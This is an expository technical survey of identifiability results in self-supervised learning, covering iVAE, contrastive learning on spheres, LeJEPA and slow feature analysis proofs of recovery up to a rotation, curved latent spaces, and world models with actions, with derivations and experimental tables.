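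The model also allows noisy observations and fewer latent variables than measurements. With five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 points, iVAE's outputs had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true variables, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentanglement methods failed. Khemakhem and colleagues also built a dataset in which one observed coordinate was enough to distinguish the segments. Time-contrastive learning classified these segments accurately without separating the latent variables, while iVAE, which models the whole distribution, still recovered them. This result doesn't contradict the theorem for time-contrastive learning, because with infinite data the classifier would have had to learn the densities exactly. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew a claim that the iVAE theory covers discrete observations, after finding an error in the proof.

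### Contrastive learning on a sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, studied a family of losses that was already in wide use. For a positive pair (x, x′) and M unrelated observations x₁, …, x_M, the InfoNCE loss is the average of

−log [e^{f(x)·f(x′)/τ} / (e^{f(x)·f(x′)/τ} + Σₘ e^{f(x)·f(xₘ)/τ})],

where all representations lie on a sphere and τ is a fixed constant called the temperature. The loss is low when the representations of a positive pair point in similar directions and those of unrelated observations don't.

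The theorem assumes that the latent states are spread uniformly over the unit sphere and that the partner z′ of a state z has a density proportional to exp(κz·z′). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on the sphere. The larger κ is, the closer z′ tends to be to z.

As M grows, the sum over unrelated observations approaches an integral over the sphere, because their latent states are uniform. Up to constants, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the true distribution of z′ given z and a model distribution

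q_h(z′ | z) ∝ exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Taking logarithms gives

h(z)·h(z′)/τ = κz·z′ + c(z).

If the representations have length r = √(τκ), which a learnable scale at the end of the encoder can provide, then setting z′ = z shows that c(z) = 0. Therefore

h(z)·h(z′) = r² z·z′.

The angle between any two latent states thus equals the angle between their representations. A map with this property must be linear. Let e₁, …, e_N be the coordinate axes of the latent space. Their images h(eᵢ) are perpendicular and have length r, so we can use them as axes for the representation. The component of h(z) along the i-th of these axes is h(z)·h(eᵢ)/r = rzᵢ, so h(z) = z₁h(e₁) + … + z_N h(e_N), which is a rotation or reflection of z scaled by r.

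Other distances can remove the rotation as well. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a second theorem for latent states spread uniformly over a convex region such as a box. The density of pairs falls off as exp(−δ(z, z′)), and the loss uses the same distance δ. In general, the state is recovered up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). If δ is the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates, only reordering, sign changes and rescaling remain. Under this distance, a step of (1, 1) has length 2, but a 45-degree rotation turns it into (1.41, 0), which has length 1.41, so the rotation changes the distances used in the loss. The same holds for other Lᵖ distances, but not for ordinary Euclidean distance, where p = 2.

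### When the loss assumes the wrong pairs

Nobody knows the true distribution of positive pairs in a real dataset, so it matters how well the latent variables can be recovered when the assumed distribution is wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten latent variables and found that linear recovery was hardly affected. R² was 0.994 when every assumption held, and about 0.999 when κ was wrong by a factor of ten or when the pairs differed by Gaussian or Laplace noise instead.

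Recovering the separate variables is more fragile. In the next table, the latent states lie in a box and the two states in each pair differ by Laplace noise, which does single out the coordinate axes. The score is the average correlation between each true variable and its best-matching learned coordinate.

| Pairs assumed by the loss | Encoder output confined to a box | Encoder output unbounded |
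|---|---|---|
| Laplace (correct) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Gaussian (wrong) | 99.8% | 59.7% |

A loss designed for Gaussian pairs treats all directions alike, so an unbounded encoder trained with it can return any rotation of the latent variables. Confining the encoder's output to a box fixes the axes, and a loss that assumes the wrong distribution for the pairs then does not hurt recovery.

Contrastive learning fails more seriously when the latent states as a whole are more tightly clustered than the states paired with any single state as positives. Positive pairs then look like unrelated pairs, and the accuracy of even linear recovery drops sharply.

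### Matching latent distributions

Later work relaxed the requirement of uniform latent states and extended the theory beyond contrastive losses. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, start from a model distribution P for pairs of representations and maximize

E[log P(f(x), f(x′))] + H(f(x), f(x′)),

where H is the entropy of the learned pairs. This sum is largest when the learned pairs follow P exactly. The first term does the work of alignment, and the second prevents collapse. Different choices of P, together with different ways of estimating the entropy, lead to many familiar methods. Contrastive learning on a sphere uses the von Mises–Fisher model, and VICReg uses Gaussian differences between partners. A JEPA with a stop-gradient uses a Gaussian centred on the predictor's output, and the stop-gradient acts as a rough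 way of keeping entropy high.

An invertible recoding of either of two views of the same thing leaves the mutual information between them unchanged. Maximizing mutual information, a popular account of how such methods work, therefore can't explain why training would produce one code rather than another. In this framework, VICReg and the usual contrastive loss contain an extra mutual-information term, but when Mikulasch and Zenke removed it, linear probes on three image datasets showed no systematic difference.

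In one identifiability theorem for prediction from the past, the next latent state must equal a possibly nonlinear function of the past plus Gaussian noise with a fixed, full-rank covariance. The learned model must have the same form, the encoder must be invertible on the data, and the predictions must cover the latent space. Under these conditions, the optimal representation is an affine function of the true state.

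The argument resembles the one for time-contrastive learning, with different pasts in place of different segments. If we scale the noise so that its covariance is the identity and take two pasts that predict the means m and m₀, the two log densities of the next state differ by (m − m₀)·z plus a constant. In the learned representation they differ by (m̂ − m̂₀)·h(z) plus a constant, where m̂ and m̂₀ are the learned predictions, because the volume factor again cancels. Equating the two differences for enough pasts gives n independent equations, and solving them shows that h is affine. The iVAE theory would also lead us to expect a linear ambiguity, since only the means change.

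This theorem excludes the cubed code from the earlier example. Cubing stretches the noise more where z is large, so the errors can't stay Gaussian with a fixed variance. The theorem does not cover the frictionless spring, which has no noise.

The states can have any distribution over the whole dataset here. LeJEPA fixes that distribution too, and Klindt and colleagues use that constraint to narrow the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection in a Gaussian world. Their proof also drops the common assumption that h is smooth and invertible. Other results recover only the content that both members of a pair share, rather than the full state.

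To test the theorem, Mikulasch and Zenke simulated a point moving in two dimensions with nonlinear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and trained models on distorted images of it. A method with an explicit entropy estimate recovered the point's position with an R² of 0.94. Stop-gradient training only approximates the theorem's objective. It recovered the position only approximately, although it had reached an R² of 0.99 on an easier video with linear dynamics, using a linear predictor.

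### The data and the loss have to fit each other

All of these proofs depend on extra structure in the data, and the loss has to be able to use it. No loss can rule out the spiral from segments A and B alone. Laplace pairs contain enough information to determine the axes, but a loss built for Gaussian pairs doesn't use that information unless the encoder's output has axes of its own.

Trained world models are not guaranteed to fit the theory's assumptions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three of them on simple control tasks and found that none solved the tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. One explanation they suggest is a mismatch between the theory's assumptions and practice. For example, their simulators are deterministic, so once the state and action are given, there is none of the Gaussian noise that a theorem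 like Mikulasch and Zenke's relies on.

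## Proofs that a JEPA recovers the state up to a rotation

LeJEPA's loss has two terms, and an encoder can minimize either one alone without recovering the state. A constant encoder aligns every positive pair perfectly, and the spiral code is exactly Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that, in a suitable Gaussian world, the only Gaussian representations with the lowest possible alignment loss are rotations and reflections of the true latent state. They checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard results that its library lacked in a usable form.

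### The world and the learner

The theory considers worlds with three properties. The latent variables are independent and move independently of one another. The two states in a positive pair have the same distribution, which is known as stationarity. Finally, each variable follows a fixed rule plus noise,

zᵢ′ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ,

where the noise ηᵢ does not depend on zᵢ. Brownian motion has this form, and so does a short step of any continuous diffusion with constant noise strength.

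The main theorem is about one world in this class. Its N latent variables are standard Gaussians, and

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is also standard Gaussian and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks the state towards zero and the noise restores the lost variance, so z′ has the same distribution as z. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process observed at two times, and ρ is the correlation between each variable and its partner. For the robot arm, it would mean that both joints wander randomly around a central pose.

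Klindt and colleagues give two reasons for choosing Gaussian latents. A Gaussian distribution adds the least structure beyond a given mean and covariance, and quantities that sum many small influences tend to be Gaussian. They acknowledge that these arguments are not evidence.

The learner chooses the composed map h to minimize E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian. It need not be smooth or even invertible. Because the constraint fixes the variance of every coordinate at one, expanding the square gives

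E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)].

The learner is therefore looking for N uncorrelated functions of the state that correlate as strongly as possible across positive pairs.

### Slow features and the transition operator

Slow feature analysis, an older method, solves nearly the same problem. It began as a model of how the visual system learns invariances, and it looks for functions of a changing signal that vary as slowly as possible. It minimizes the variance of the output's time derivative, with constraints that exclude a constant output (*How slow is slow?*, 2009). With several uncorrelated outputs of variance one, this objective amounts to LeJEPA's alignment loss under whitening.

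If the encoder can be any function and the observation map loses no information, every function of the state z is also a function of the observation. The optimal outputs are then the same for every such map, as *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) notes. We can therefore ignore the observation map and ask which functions of the state are slowest.

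The transition operator T answers this question. It takes a function φ of the state and returns the value we expect φ to have at the partner state:

(Tφ)(z) = E[φ(z′) | z].

If Tφ = λφ, then φ is an eigenfunction, and λ is its correlation across pairs. In the Gaussian world, the function φ(z) = z has λ = ρ. For the quadratic z² − 1, averaging over the noise gives

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

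so λ = ρ². The same calculation for z³ − 3z gives ρ³.

These functions are the first three Hermite polynomials, which play the role for Gaussian variables that sines and cosines play for periodic signals. To prove the pattern for every degree, we can pack all of them into one exponential:

Σₖ tᵏ Heₖ(z)/k! = exp(tz − t²/2).

If we replace z by z′ and average over the noise, the right side becomes exp(ρtz − ρ²t²/2), which is the same exponential with ρt in place of t. Comparing powers of t gives E[Heₖ(z′) | z] = ρᵏHeₖ(z). With several latent variables, the eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, and each eigenvalue is ρ raised to the product's total degree. For example, z₁z₂ has degree two, so its correlation with z₁′z₂′ is ρ².

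### Why nonlinearity costs alignment

Any coordinate of the representation with mean zero and variance one is a sum of such eigenfunctions. Let w_d be the share of its variance at degree d. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated across pairs, so there are no cross terms, and

E[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)] = w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The middle expression is a weighted average of ρ and smaller numbers. It equals ρ only if w₁ = 1, which means the coordinate is linear. An optimal encoder therefore has the form h(z) = Qz, and identity covariance requires QQᵀ = I. The minimum loss is 2(1 − ρ)N. The encoded state follows the same dynamics as the original, since Qz′ = ρQz + √(1 − ρ²) Qη and Qη is again standard Gaussian.

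The table shows the cost of nonlinearity for several codes at ρ = 0.9.

| Code | Share of variance by degree | Correlation across pairs | Loss per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | All in degree 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Half linear, half quadratic | 0.5 in degree 1, 0.5 in degree 2 | 0.855 | 0.29 |
| z³/√15 | 0.6 in degree 1, 0.4 in degree 3 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| (z² − 1)/√2 | All in degree 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
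| Spiral | About 0.01 in degree 1, the rest in degree 3 or higher | At most 0.73 | At least 0.53 |

The proof uses the mean and covariance of the representation but not its Gaussian shape. In this world, whitening is therefore enough to recover the state up to a rotation, and the rest of LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint is redundant.

### When the loss is only close to its minimum

Trained encoders don't reach the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error for imperfect ones. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds 2(1 − ρ) times the total variance of the representation. Let ε be the distance between its covariance matrix and the identity (the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries). With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

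E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

Moving one unit of variance from degree 1 to degree 2 raises the loss by 2(ρ − ρ²), and moving it to a higher degree raises the loss more. An excess loss of δ therefore allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The squared term accounts for the distortion of the linear part, whose scale is slightly off in some directions.

The half-quadratic code in the table has an excess of 0.29 − 0.2 = 0.09. It is whitened, so ε = 0, and D = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, which equals the nonlinear share of its variance. The bound is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while the true squared distance to the nearest copy of z is 0.59.

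The bound is much looser in high dimensions because it squares D, which is a sum over all the coordinates. With 1,000 latent variables and an excess of 0.01 on each, D is about 56 and the bound is about 3,100, although the total variance of the state is only 1,000. This looseness is mostly an artefact of the proof's last step. Under exact whitening, a direction with nonlinear variance ν keeps a linear part of scale √(1 − ν), which differs from 1 by at most ν. Since ν is at most 1, the squared differences add up to at most D. The total error is then at most 2D, or about 111 in this example.

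For a fixed excess, the bound is weak when the correlation ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, an excess of 0.09 gives D = 4.5 for a single coordinate, which is too large to be informative. But the minimum loss is also much smaller when ρ is near 1. If training gets within 10% of the minimum, D per coordinate is 0.1/ρ, which is 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.1 at ρ = 0.99.

A larger gap between theory and practice is that real training treats the Gaussian requirement as a penalty and trades it off against alignment. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the world has finitely many states. Its smallest example has two scenes, each in two versions that differ in a nuisance variable (a factor, such as lighting, that affects the picture but that the designer does not want in the state). Positive pairs usually show the same scene, with the nuisance variable redrawn each time.

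An encoder that ignores the nuisance variable has only two possible outputs, so it fits a Gaussian poorly. Another encoder could output 0.1 or 1.3 for the two versions of one scene and −0.1 or −1.3 for those of the other. This worsens alignment but improves the Gaussian fit by more. Its total loss is about 0.369, while every encoder that ignores the nuisance variable has a loss above 0.417. Every global optimum therefore depends on the nuisance variable. Swapping the outputs for the two versions of one scene then gives an equally good encoder that is not a sign flip of the first, so recovery up to a rotation or reflection also fails.

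Xu proves that nuisance variation also survives in a world with 513 scenes and 512 exactly whitened outputs. Neither example contradicts the theorem, because finitely many scenes cannot have a Gaussian distribution. In the Gaussian world, the true state already fits the target, so adding nuisance variation would not improve the encoder's fit.

### What the theorem assumes

All the latent variables have the same correlation ρ. If one variable had a correlation of 0.9 and another 0.7, the square of the first would have a correlation of 0.81, so an encoder with two outputs would keep the first variable and its square and drop the second variable.

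Unequal rates are sometimes useful. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014), in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, used them to separate independent sources one at a time. Their algorithm finds the slowest source, removes every function of it from the data, and repeats. It reliably recovered two audio signals from a complicated nonlinear mixture, but Klindt and colleagues consider it fragile with more sources because errors accumulate with each round.

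The theorem also assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as there are latent variables. With fewer outputs, an optimal encoder keeps some set of perpendicular linear combinations of the state, and the loss doesn't determine which. With more outputs, whitening forces the encoder to add nonlinear functions such as z₁z₂. Rotating all the outputs together doesn't change the loss, so each output may mix linear and quadratic parts. A linear regression on all the outputs could still recover z.

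LeJEPA has no predictor, but in the Gaussian world the Hermite expansion shows that the result survives even a nonlinear one. Whatever function P the predictor computes, P(h(z)) depends only on z. Its error therefore cannot be smaller than the variance of h(z′) that remains once z is known:

E‖h(z′) − P(h(z))‖² ≥ Σᵢ (1 − w₁ρ² − w₂ρ⁴ − …) ≥ N(1 − ρ²).

Here w₁, w₂, … are the shares for coordinate i. The right-hand bound is reached only if every coordinate is linear. At ρ = 0.9, the linear code has an error of 0.19 per coordinate, while the half-quadratic code has an error of at least 0.27 with any predictor. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning for predictors that also receive actions, and replaces the assumption of equal correlations with a condition on how far apart they may be.

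### Planning with a rotated state

Suppose the encoder has recovered h(z) = Qz, and a planner wants the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost. The planning theorem of Klindt and colleagues applies if the cost ℓ(z, a) of a state and an action satisfies

ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every rotation or reflection R,

and any cost on the final state is equally unaffected by R. Planning in the learned coordinates then gives the same plan and the same expected cost as planning with the true state. For any sequence of actions, the learned trajectory is Qz₀, Qz₁, Qz₂ and so on, and each of these states costs as much as the original.

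Read literally, the condition lets the cost depend on the state only through the state's distance from the origin. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) rightly calls it strong. The goal-reaching cost ‖z − z*‖² satisfies a looser version. It changes if we rotate only z, but a planner that gets z* by encoding an image of the goal rotates both, which leaves the distance unchanged.

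A cost that depends on only one variable needs more care. Suppose the shoulder angle should stay near zero, so the true cost is θ₀². Under the 45-degree rotation from before, the first learned number is (θ₀ − θ₁)/√2. If an engineer penalized its square, the pose (1, 1) would have a cost of 0 instead of its true cost of 1, and the planner would treat that pose as optimal. The engineer could translate the true cost into the learned coordinates, but would first need to estimate Q, for example from a few poses with known angles.

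The theorem also takes the effect of actions as given. Positive pairs without actions contain no information about how the state responds to a motor command, so the predictor still has to learn that response. Klindt and colleagues show only that rotating the state does not make the response harder to learn, because linear dynamics remain linear and Gaussian noise remains Gaussian.

### Why the guarantee singles out Gaussian latents

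The converse theorem applies to the wider class of worlds with independent, stationary latent variables and additive noise. If every optimal whitened encoder in such a world is linear, then the latent variables must be Gaussian. This follows directly under LeJEPA's own constraint that the embeddings be Gaussian, because an invertible linear map of a non-Gaussian vector cannot be Gaussian. The theorem shows that it also holds under the weaker constraint of whitening.

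The proof treats each transition as a short step of a continuous diffusion with constant noise strength K. If p is the density of one latent variable, its slow features satisfy

Kφ″ + K(log p)′φ′ = −λφ.

Suppose φ(z) = z is a solution. Then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1, so K(log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives log p = −λz²/(2K) + constant, so p is a Gaussian density.

Losing this guarantee can do little harm. *Global Navigation Using Predictable and Slow Feature Analysis in Multiroom Environments* (2018) proves that the slowest feature of a single variable always rises or always falls as the variable increases, so it preserves the order of the values and only bends the scale. For example, if a variable z diffuses between two walls at −1 and 1, its slowest feature is sin(πz/2). The walls put this variable outside the theorem's class, but the equation between them is the same. A linear probe would recover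 z from this feature with an R² of 0.986.

The bending is harder to undo when several latent variables share one non-Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues sketch an argument that the optimal encoder first bends each variable and then rotates the result, so that each output mixes several bent variables. They leave a rigorous proof for future work.

The forward theorem needs the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck transition as well as Gaussian latents. In an example that Klindt and colleagues credit to Siddharth Ancha, the transition flips the sign of z whenever |z| is below 1, then applies the usual step with ρ and noise. The distribution stays Gaussian and the noise stays additive, but at ρ = 0.9 the correlation of z with its partner drops to 0.54, while the correlation for z³/√15 is still 0.82. A whitened encoder would therefore learn the cubed code instead of the true state. Klindt and colleagues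 point out that no continuous diffusion produces such sign flips over a short interval.

A second proof of the forward theorem shows how much the converse depends on the learner. When the noise is very small and equal in all directions, the alignment loss measures how much h stretches the latent space. A smooth, invertible map that preserves a distribution cannot shrink volumes on average, so it stretches least when it preserves every length, which makes it a rigid motion. The argument also holds for non-Gaussian latent states, provided that the representation has to match their true distribution.

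If, for example, the latent variables were independent with densities proportional to exp(−z⁴), and the designer used that distribution as the target, the variables would be recovered up to their order and signs. This is a stronger result than in the Gaussian case, where they are recovered only up to a rotation, but the designer has to know the distribution in advance.

### Spheres and tori

Some states are not sets of independent real numbers. A camera's viewing direction, for example, is a point on a sphere. The robot arm's shoulder angle repeats after every full turn, so the observation map sends angles a full turn apart to the same observation. We can avoid this by representing each joint as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Two joints then give a point on a torus in four dimensions.

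*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to such spaces. The latent state lies on a smooth surface in d-dimensional space and has distribution p. A random walk along the surface, which leaves p unchanged, connects the two states in a pair. The learner aligns pairs as before, but the representation must lie on the same surface and have the same distribution p.

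After a random walk of duration t on a circle, the correlation with the starting value is e^(−t) for cos θ and e^(−4t) for cos 2θ. If the correlation is 0.9 for the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, it is only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The sines and cosines play the same role as Hermite polynomials in the Gaussian case, and the coordinates are again the functions whose correlation decays most slowly.

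A world of this kind is linearly admissible if, for some λ > 0:

1. The density at each point of the surface is proportional to exp(−λ‖z‖²/2). If all points are equally far from the origin, this means a uniform distribution.
2. The surface satisfies Δz = −λz^⊥, where Δ is the surface's version of the second derivative and z^⊥ is the part of the position vector perpendicular to the surface. Together with the first condition, this makes every coordinate an eigenfunction with correlation e^(−λt).
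3. No other non-constant function of the state, apart from linear combinations of the coordinates, changes as slowly.

In every linearly admissible world whose coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variances, the optimal encoders are exactly the rotations and reflections that map the surface onto itself. Gaussian space, the uniform sphere, the uniform torus made of equal circles, and the product of two equal spheres all qualify. A torus with unequal circles does not, because a random walk takes longer to get around the larger circle, so that circle's coordinates change more slowly.

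The result for the sphere agrees with the contrastive theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues, although it uses a different loss and different pairs. The torus gives a stronger guarantee for the arm than the Gaussian world does. The only rotations and reflections that preserve the torus turn a circle, reverse a circle or swap the two circles, so the encoder recovers each joint angle separately, up to its zero point, its direction and which joint it belongs to. This guarantee requires matching the target distribution exactly, because whitening alone would allow any rotation in four dimensions.

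None of this contradicts the converse of Klindt and colleagues, which applies to worlds with independent coordinates and additive noise. The coordinates of a point on a sphere are not independent, and additive noise would push the point off the surface.

Nicollier and colleagues prove their own converse, that linear recovery implies linear admissibility. It applies only when an encoder with the right distribution can reach the lowest loss that the slowest functions allow. In the world with densities proportional to exp(−z⁴), the slowest functions are nonlinear transformations of the variables and generally have the wrong distribution. Linear recovery can succeed there even though the world is not linearly admissible.

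### How far the nonlinear competitors lie behind

The safety margin depends on how much faster the first nonlinear functions decay than the coordinates. They decay exactly twice as fast in the Gaussian world and 2d/(d − 1) times as fast on a sphere in d dimensions, which is three times as fast on an ordinary sphere. If the coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the best nonlinear function therefore has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 in the Gaussian world and 0.9³ = 0.73 on the ordinary sphere. If that sphere has radius one, an excess loss of 0.09 allows at most 0.09/(2 × 0.171) = 0.26 units of nonlinear variance, compared with 0.5 in the Gaussian example.

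The difference comes from the distance to the origin. In the Gaussian world this distance varies, and its square, minus the average, is a nonlinear function that decays at exactly twice the linear rate. On a sphere the distance is constant, so this function is zero. Nicollier and colleagues prove that the sphere is the only closed surface of dimension d − 1 that can have a ratio above 2 and be linearly admissible. The sphere's advantage shrinks in high dimensions as the ratio approaches 2 (it is 2.02 at d = 100). The two-joint torus lacks this advantage because products such as cos θ₀ cos θ₁ decay exactly twice as fast as the coordinates.

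### Matched and mismatched targets

To test whether the target's shape matters in practice, Nicollier and colleagues rendered images of three worlds: a robot with a Gaussian position in the plane, a model rabbit seen from uniformly random directions, and the Reacher arm with uniformly random joint angles. They trained encoders on each world with each of three targets, replacing SIGReg with a penalty adapted to each surface. The table gives the R² of a linear regression from the representation to the true coordinates on held-out images.

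| World | Gaussian target (2 outputs) | Sphere target (3 outputs) | Torus target (4 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Direction on a sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Joint angles on a torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 in five of ten runs |

The matched target gives the best score in every row, but the torus was hard to train. The other five matched torus runs averaged only 0.597, and their alignment loss was higher (0.093 compared with 0.052). Nicollier and colleagues attribute these failures to poor local optima, in which the model may have encoded only one of the two joints.

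Three of the low scores can be explained by the encoders having too few outputs, without any distortion of geometry. A linear regression from k numbers can account for at most k/d of the variance of d uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. The limits in these three cases are 2/3, 2/4 and 3/4, and the scores of 0.669, 0.493 and 0.737 almost exactly match them. Regression in the other direction, from the true coordinates to the representation, scored between 0.983 and 0.997, so the encoders seem to have kept a nearly linear copy of as many coordinates as their outputs allowed. The other three mismatches had more outputs than they needed, so they are better evidence that the wrong shape itself does harm.

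A second experiment addressed the shortage of outputs. The latent state was the starting positions of two interacting particles, one on each of two equal spheres, and the encoder's input was fifty later moments of their motion. Nicollier and colleagues compared the matched target with two Gaussian targets. The smaller had one output for each of the state's degrees of freedom, and the larger had two more, enough to hold all the coordinates. With 128 degrees of freedom, R² was 0.967 for the matched target, 0.795 for the larger Gaussian and 0.747 for the smaller one.

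Replacing SIGReg with a different Gaussian penalty raised the larger Gaussian's score to 0.846, so part of the gap came from the regularizer. The matched encoder also normalized its outputs onto two spheres, so its architecture supplied some of the right geometry. The experiment supports using a known geometry, but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the target distribution alone.

For matched targets, the training losses can be used to check whether recovery has succeeded. In the sphere world, R² was high only when both the alignment loss and the distribution penalty were close to their theoretical values. Weighting the penalty very lightly gave nearly perfect alignment but a poor distribution, and weighting it very heavily had the opposite effect. In a separate test on products of spheres, all 18 trained encoders satisfied the approximate bound. Their squared distances from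 the best linear map were between 0.02 and 0.06, and the bounds were between 0.06 and 0.10.

A designer who doesn't know the shape of the latent space still has to choose a target. Pairs of observations contain some evidence about that shape, because the correlations of the slow features don't depend on the camera, although Klindt and colleagues say that nobody can tell from observations alone whether real latent variables are Gaussian. If the latent state consists of three Gaussian variables, three slow features have correlation ρ and the next six have ρ². If it is a direction on an ordinary sphere, three have ρ and the next five have ρ³. When the first three have a correlation of 0.9, the next correlation would be 0.81 in the Gaussian world and about 0.73 on the sphere, so estimating it could rule out one of the two, provided that the encoder is flexible enough to find the slow features.

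## Proofs that use actions or added structure to fix more than a rotation

Suppose an encoder has recovered the robot arm's joint angles up to a rotation. Each learned number can still mix the shoulder and wrist angles, and the effect of a motor command on either joint is still unknown. Four recent theorems each solve one of these problems, at least partly, under additional assumptions about the data.

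### How unequal the rates can be

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues on controlled world models (a different group from the one behind *Social-JEPA*) is about the effect of actions. The world follows

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ + ξₜ,

where aₜ is the action and ξₜ is Gaussian noise that does not depend on the state or the action. The state is standard Gaussian at every step, and states and actions are jointly Gaussian. The learner trains an encoder with standard Gaussian outputs and a predictor F that receives the current representation and the action. If two margins are positive, every optimal solution satisfies

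h(z) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for a single rotation or reflection Q. The predictor then gives the correct average outcome of every action in every state, expressed in rotated coordinates.

One of the margins concerns the representation. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state, and let λ_min and λ_max be its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The margin is

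γ = λ_min − λ_max².

Here λ_min is the predictable share of the variance in the least predictable direction of the state. By the Hermite argument, the predictable share of any purely nonlinear function is at most λ_max². So if the margin is positive, every direction of the state is easier to predict than any purely nonlinear function.

Without actions, the eigenvalues are the squares of the correlation rates. Suppose the shoulder drifts slowly (correlation rate 0.99) while the wrist jitters (0.5). The margin is 0.25 − 0.96 = −0.71. The square of the shoulder variable has a correlation of 0.98 across pairs, so under whitening alone, an encoder with two outputs would represent it instead of the wrist. The alignment loss would be 0.06, compared with 1.02 for the true state. The encoder would need 69 outputs to include the wrist, because the shoulder's Hermite polynomials up to degree 68 all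 have correlations above 0.5.

LeJEPA's stricter Gaussian constraint excludes the squared variable, but it still doesn't guarantee that the encoder recovers the wrist. Suppose an encoder's first output has the size of z₂ and the sign of z₁, and its second output is |z₁|, transformed to be Gaussian. The sign and size of a Gaussian variable are independent, so the two outputs are independent standard Gaussians. Their correlations across pairs are about 0.65 and 0.94, which gives an alignment loss of about 0.8. This is lower than the true state's loss of 1.02, even though the encoder has lost the sign of z₂.

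With rates of 0.9 and 0.85, the square of the slower variable has a correlation of 0.81. This is below 0.85, so the square cannot displace the other variable, and the theorem applies even though the rates are unequal. The margin is 0.85² − 0.81² = 0.066.

Known actions can also raise the margin. Take rates of 0.9 and 0.5, for which it is −0.41, and let the robot drive the second variable with random commands:

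z₂′ = 0.5z₂ + 0.7a + noise.

If a is standard Gaussian and independent of the state, the predictable share of z₂ rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, and the margin becomes 0.08. The commands would be additional noise for a predictor without access to them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when an encoder misses the optimum, its squared distance from a rotated copy of the state is at most a constant times its excess loss divided by γ. They tested the margin in two-dimensional worlds with four nonlinear observation maps, including a spiral. They set one eigenvalue of R to 0.6 and varied the other from 0.1 to 0.6, so the margin changed sign at 0.36. Errors in both the state and the dynamics fell as the second eigenvalue rose, with no abrupt change at 0.36. A positive margin is therefore sufficient for recovery, but a slightly negative one does not necessarily cause failure.

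### A policy that hides the effect of its own actions

A model's predictor can be wrong about the effects of actions even when its encoder recovers the state perfectly. Suppose the state is a single number z, and the robot that collected the data always chose the action a = 0.3z. Three models that predict the next state as z′ = Az + Ba fit these data equally well, because A + 0.3B = 0.8 in each. The table shows what they predict from z = 1.

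| Model (A, B) | The policy's action, a = 0.3 | No action, a = 0 | Reversed action, a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

More data from the same policy would not help. To bring the state to zero, a planner would choose a = −0.5 under the first model and a = −0.1 under the third. Under the second, the action makes no difference. If the first model is true, choosing a = −0.1 would leave the state at 0.4.

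The actions in this example vary across states, but the robot always takes the same action in the same state. The transition margin measures how much actions vary within a state. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the action a given the state z, averaged over states. For the policy a = 0.3z, the margin is zero. If the robot adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each action, the margin is σ².

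Any positive amount of noise makes the three models distinguishable in principle, but they are hard to tell apart when the noise is small. Suppose the true model is (0.5, 1) and the learner settles on (0.2, 2). Their predictions differ by a − 0.3z, which is the exploration noise, so the wrong model's excess error on the training data is σ², or 0.01 when σ = 0.1. On actions scattered around the policy with a variance of 1, its excess error is 1, a hundred times as large.

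Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any training excess δ, some predictor has that excess and, on actions with unit variance around the policy's average, an error of δ divided by the transition margin. They construct this predictor by placing all of its error in the direction where the actions vary least. A trained model may do better, and the result gives no upper bound on a nonlinear predictor's error on unfamiliar actions.

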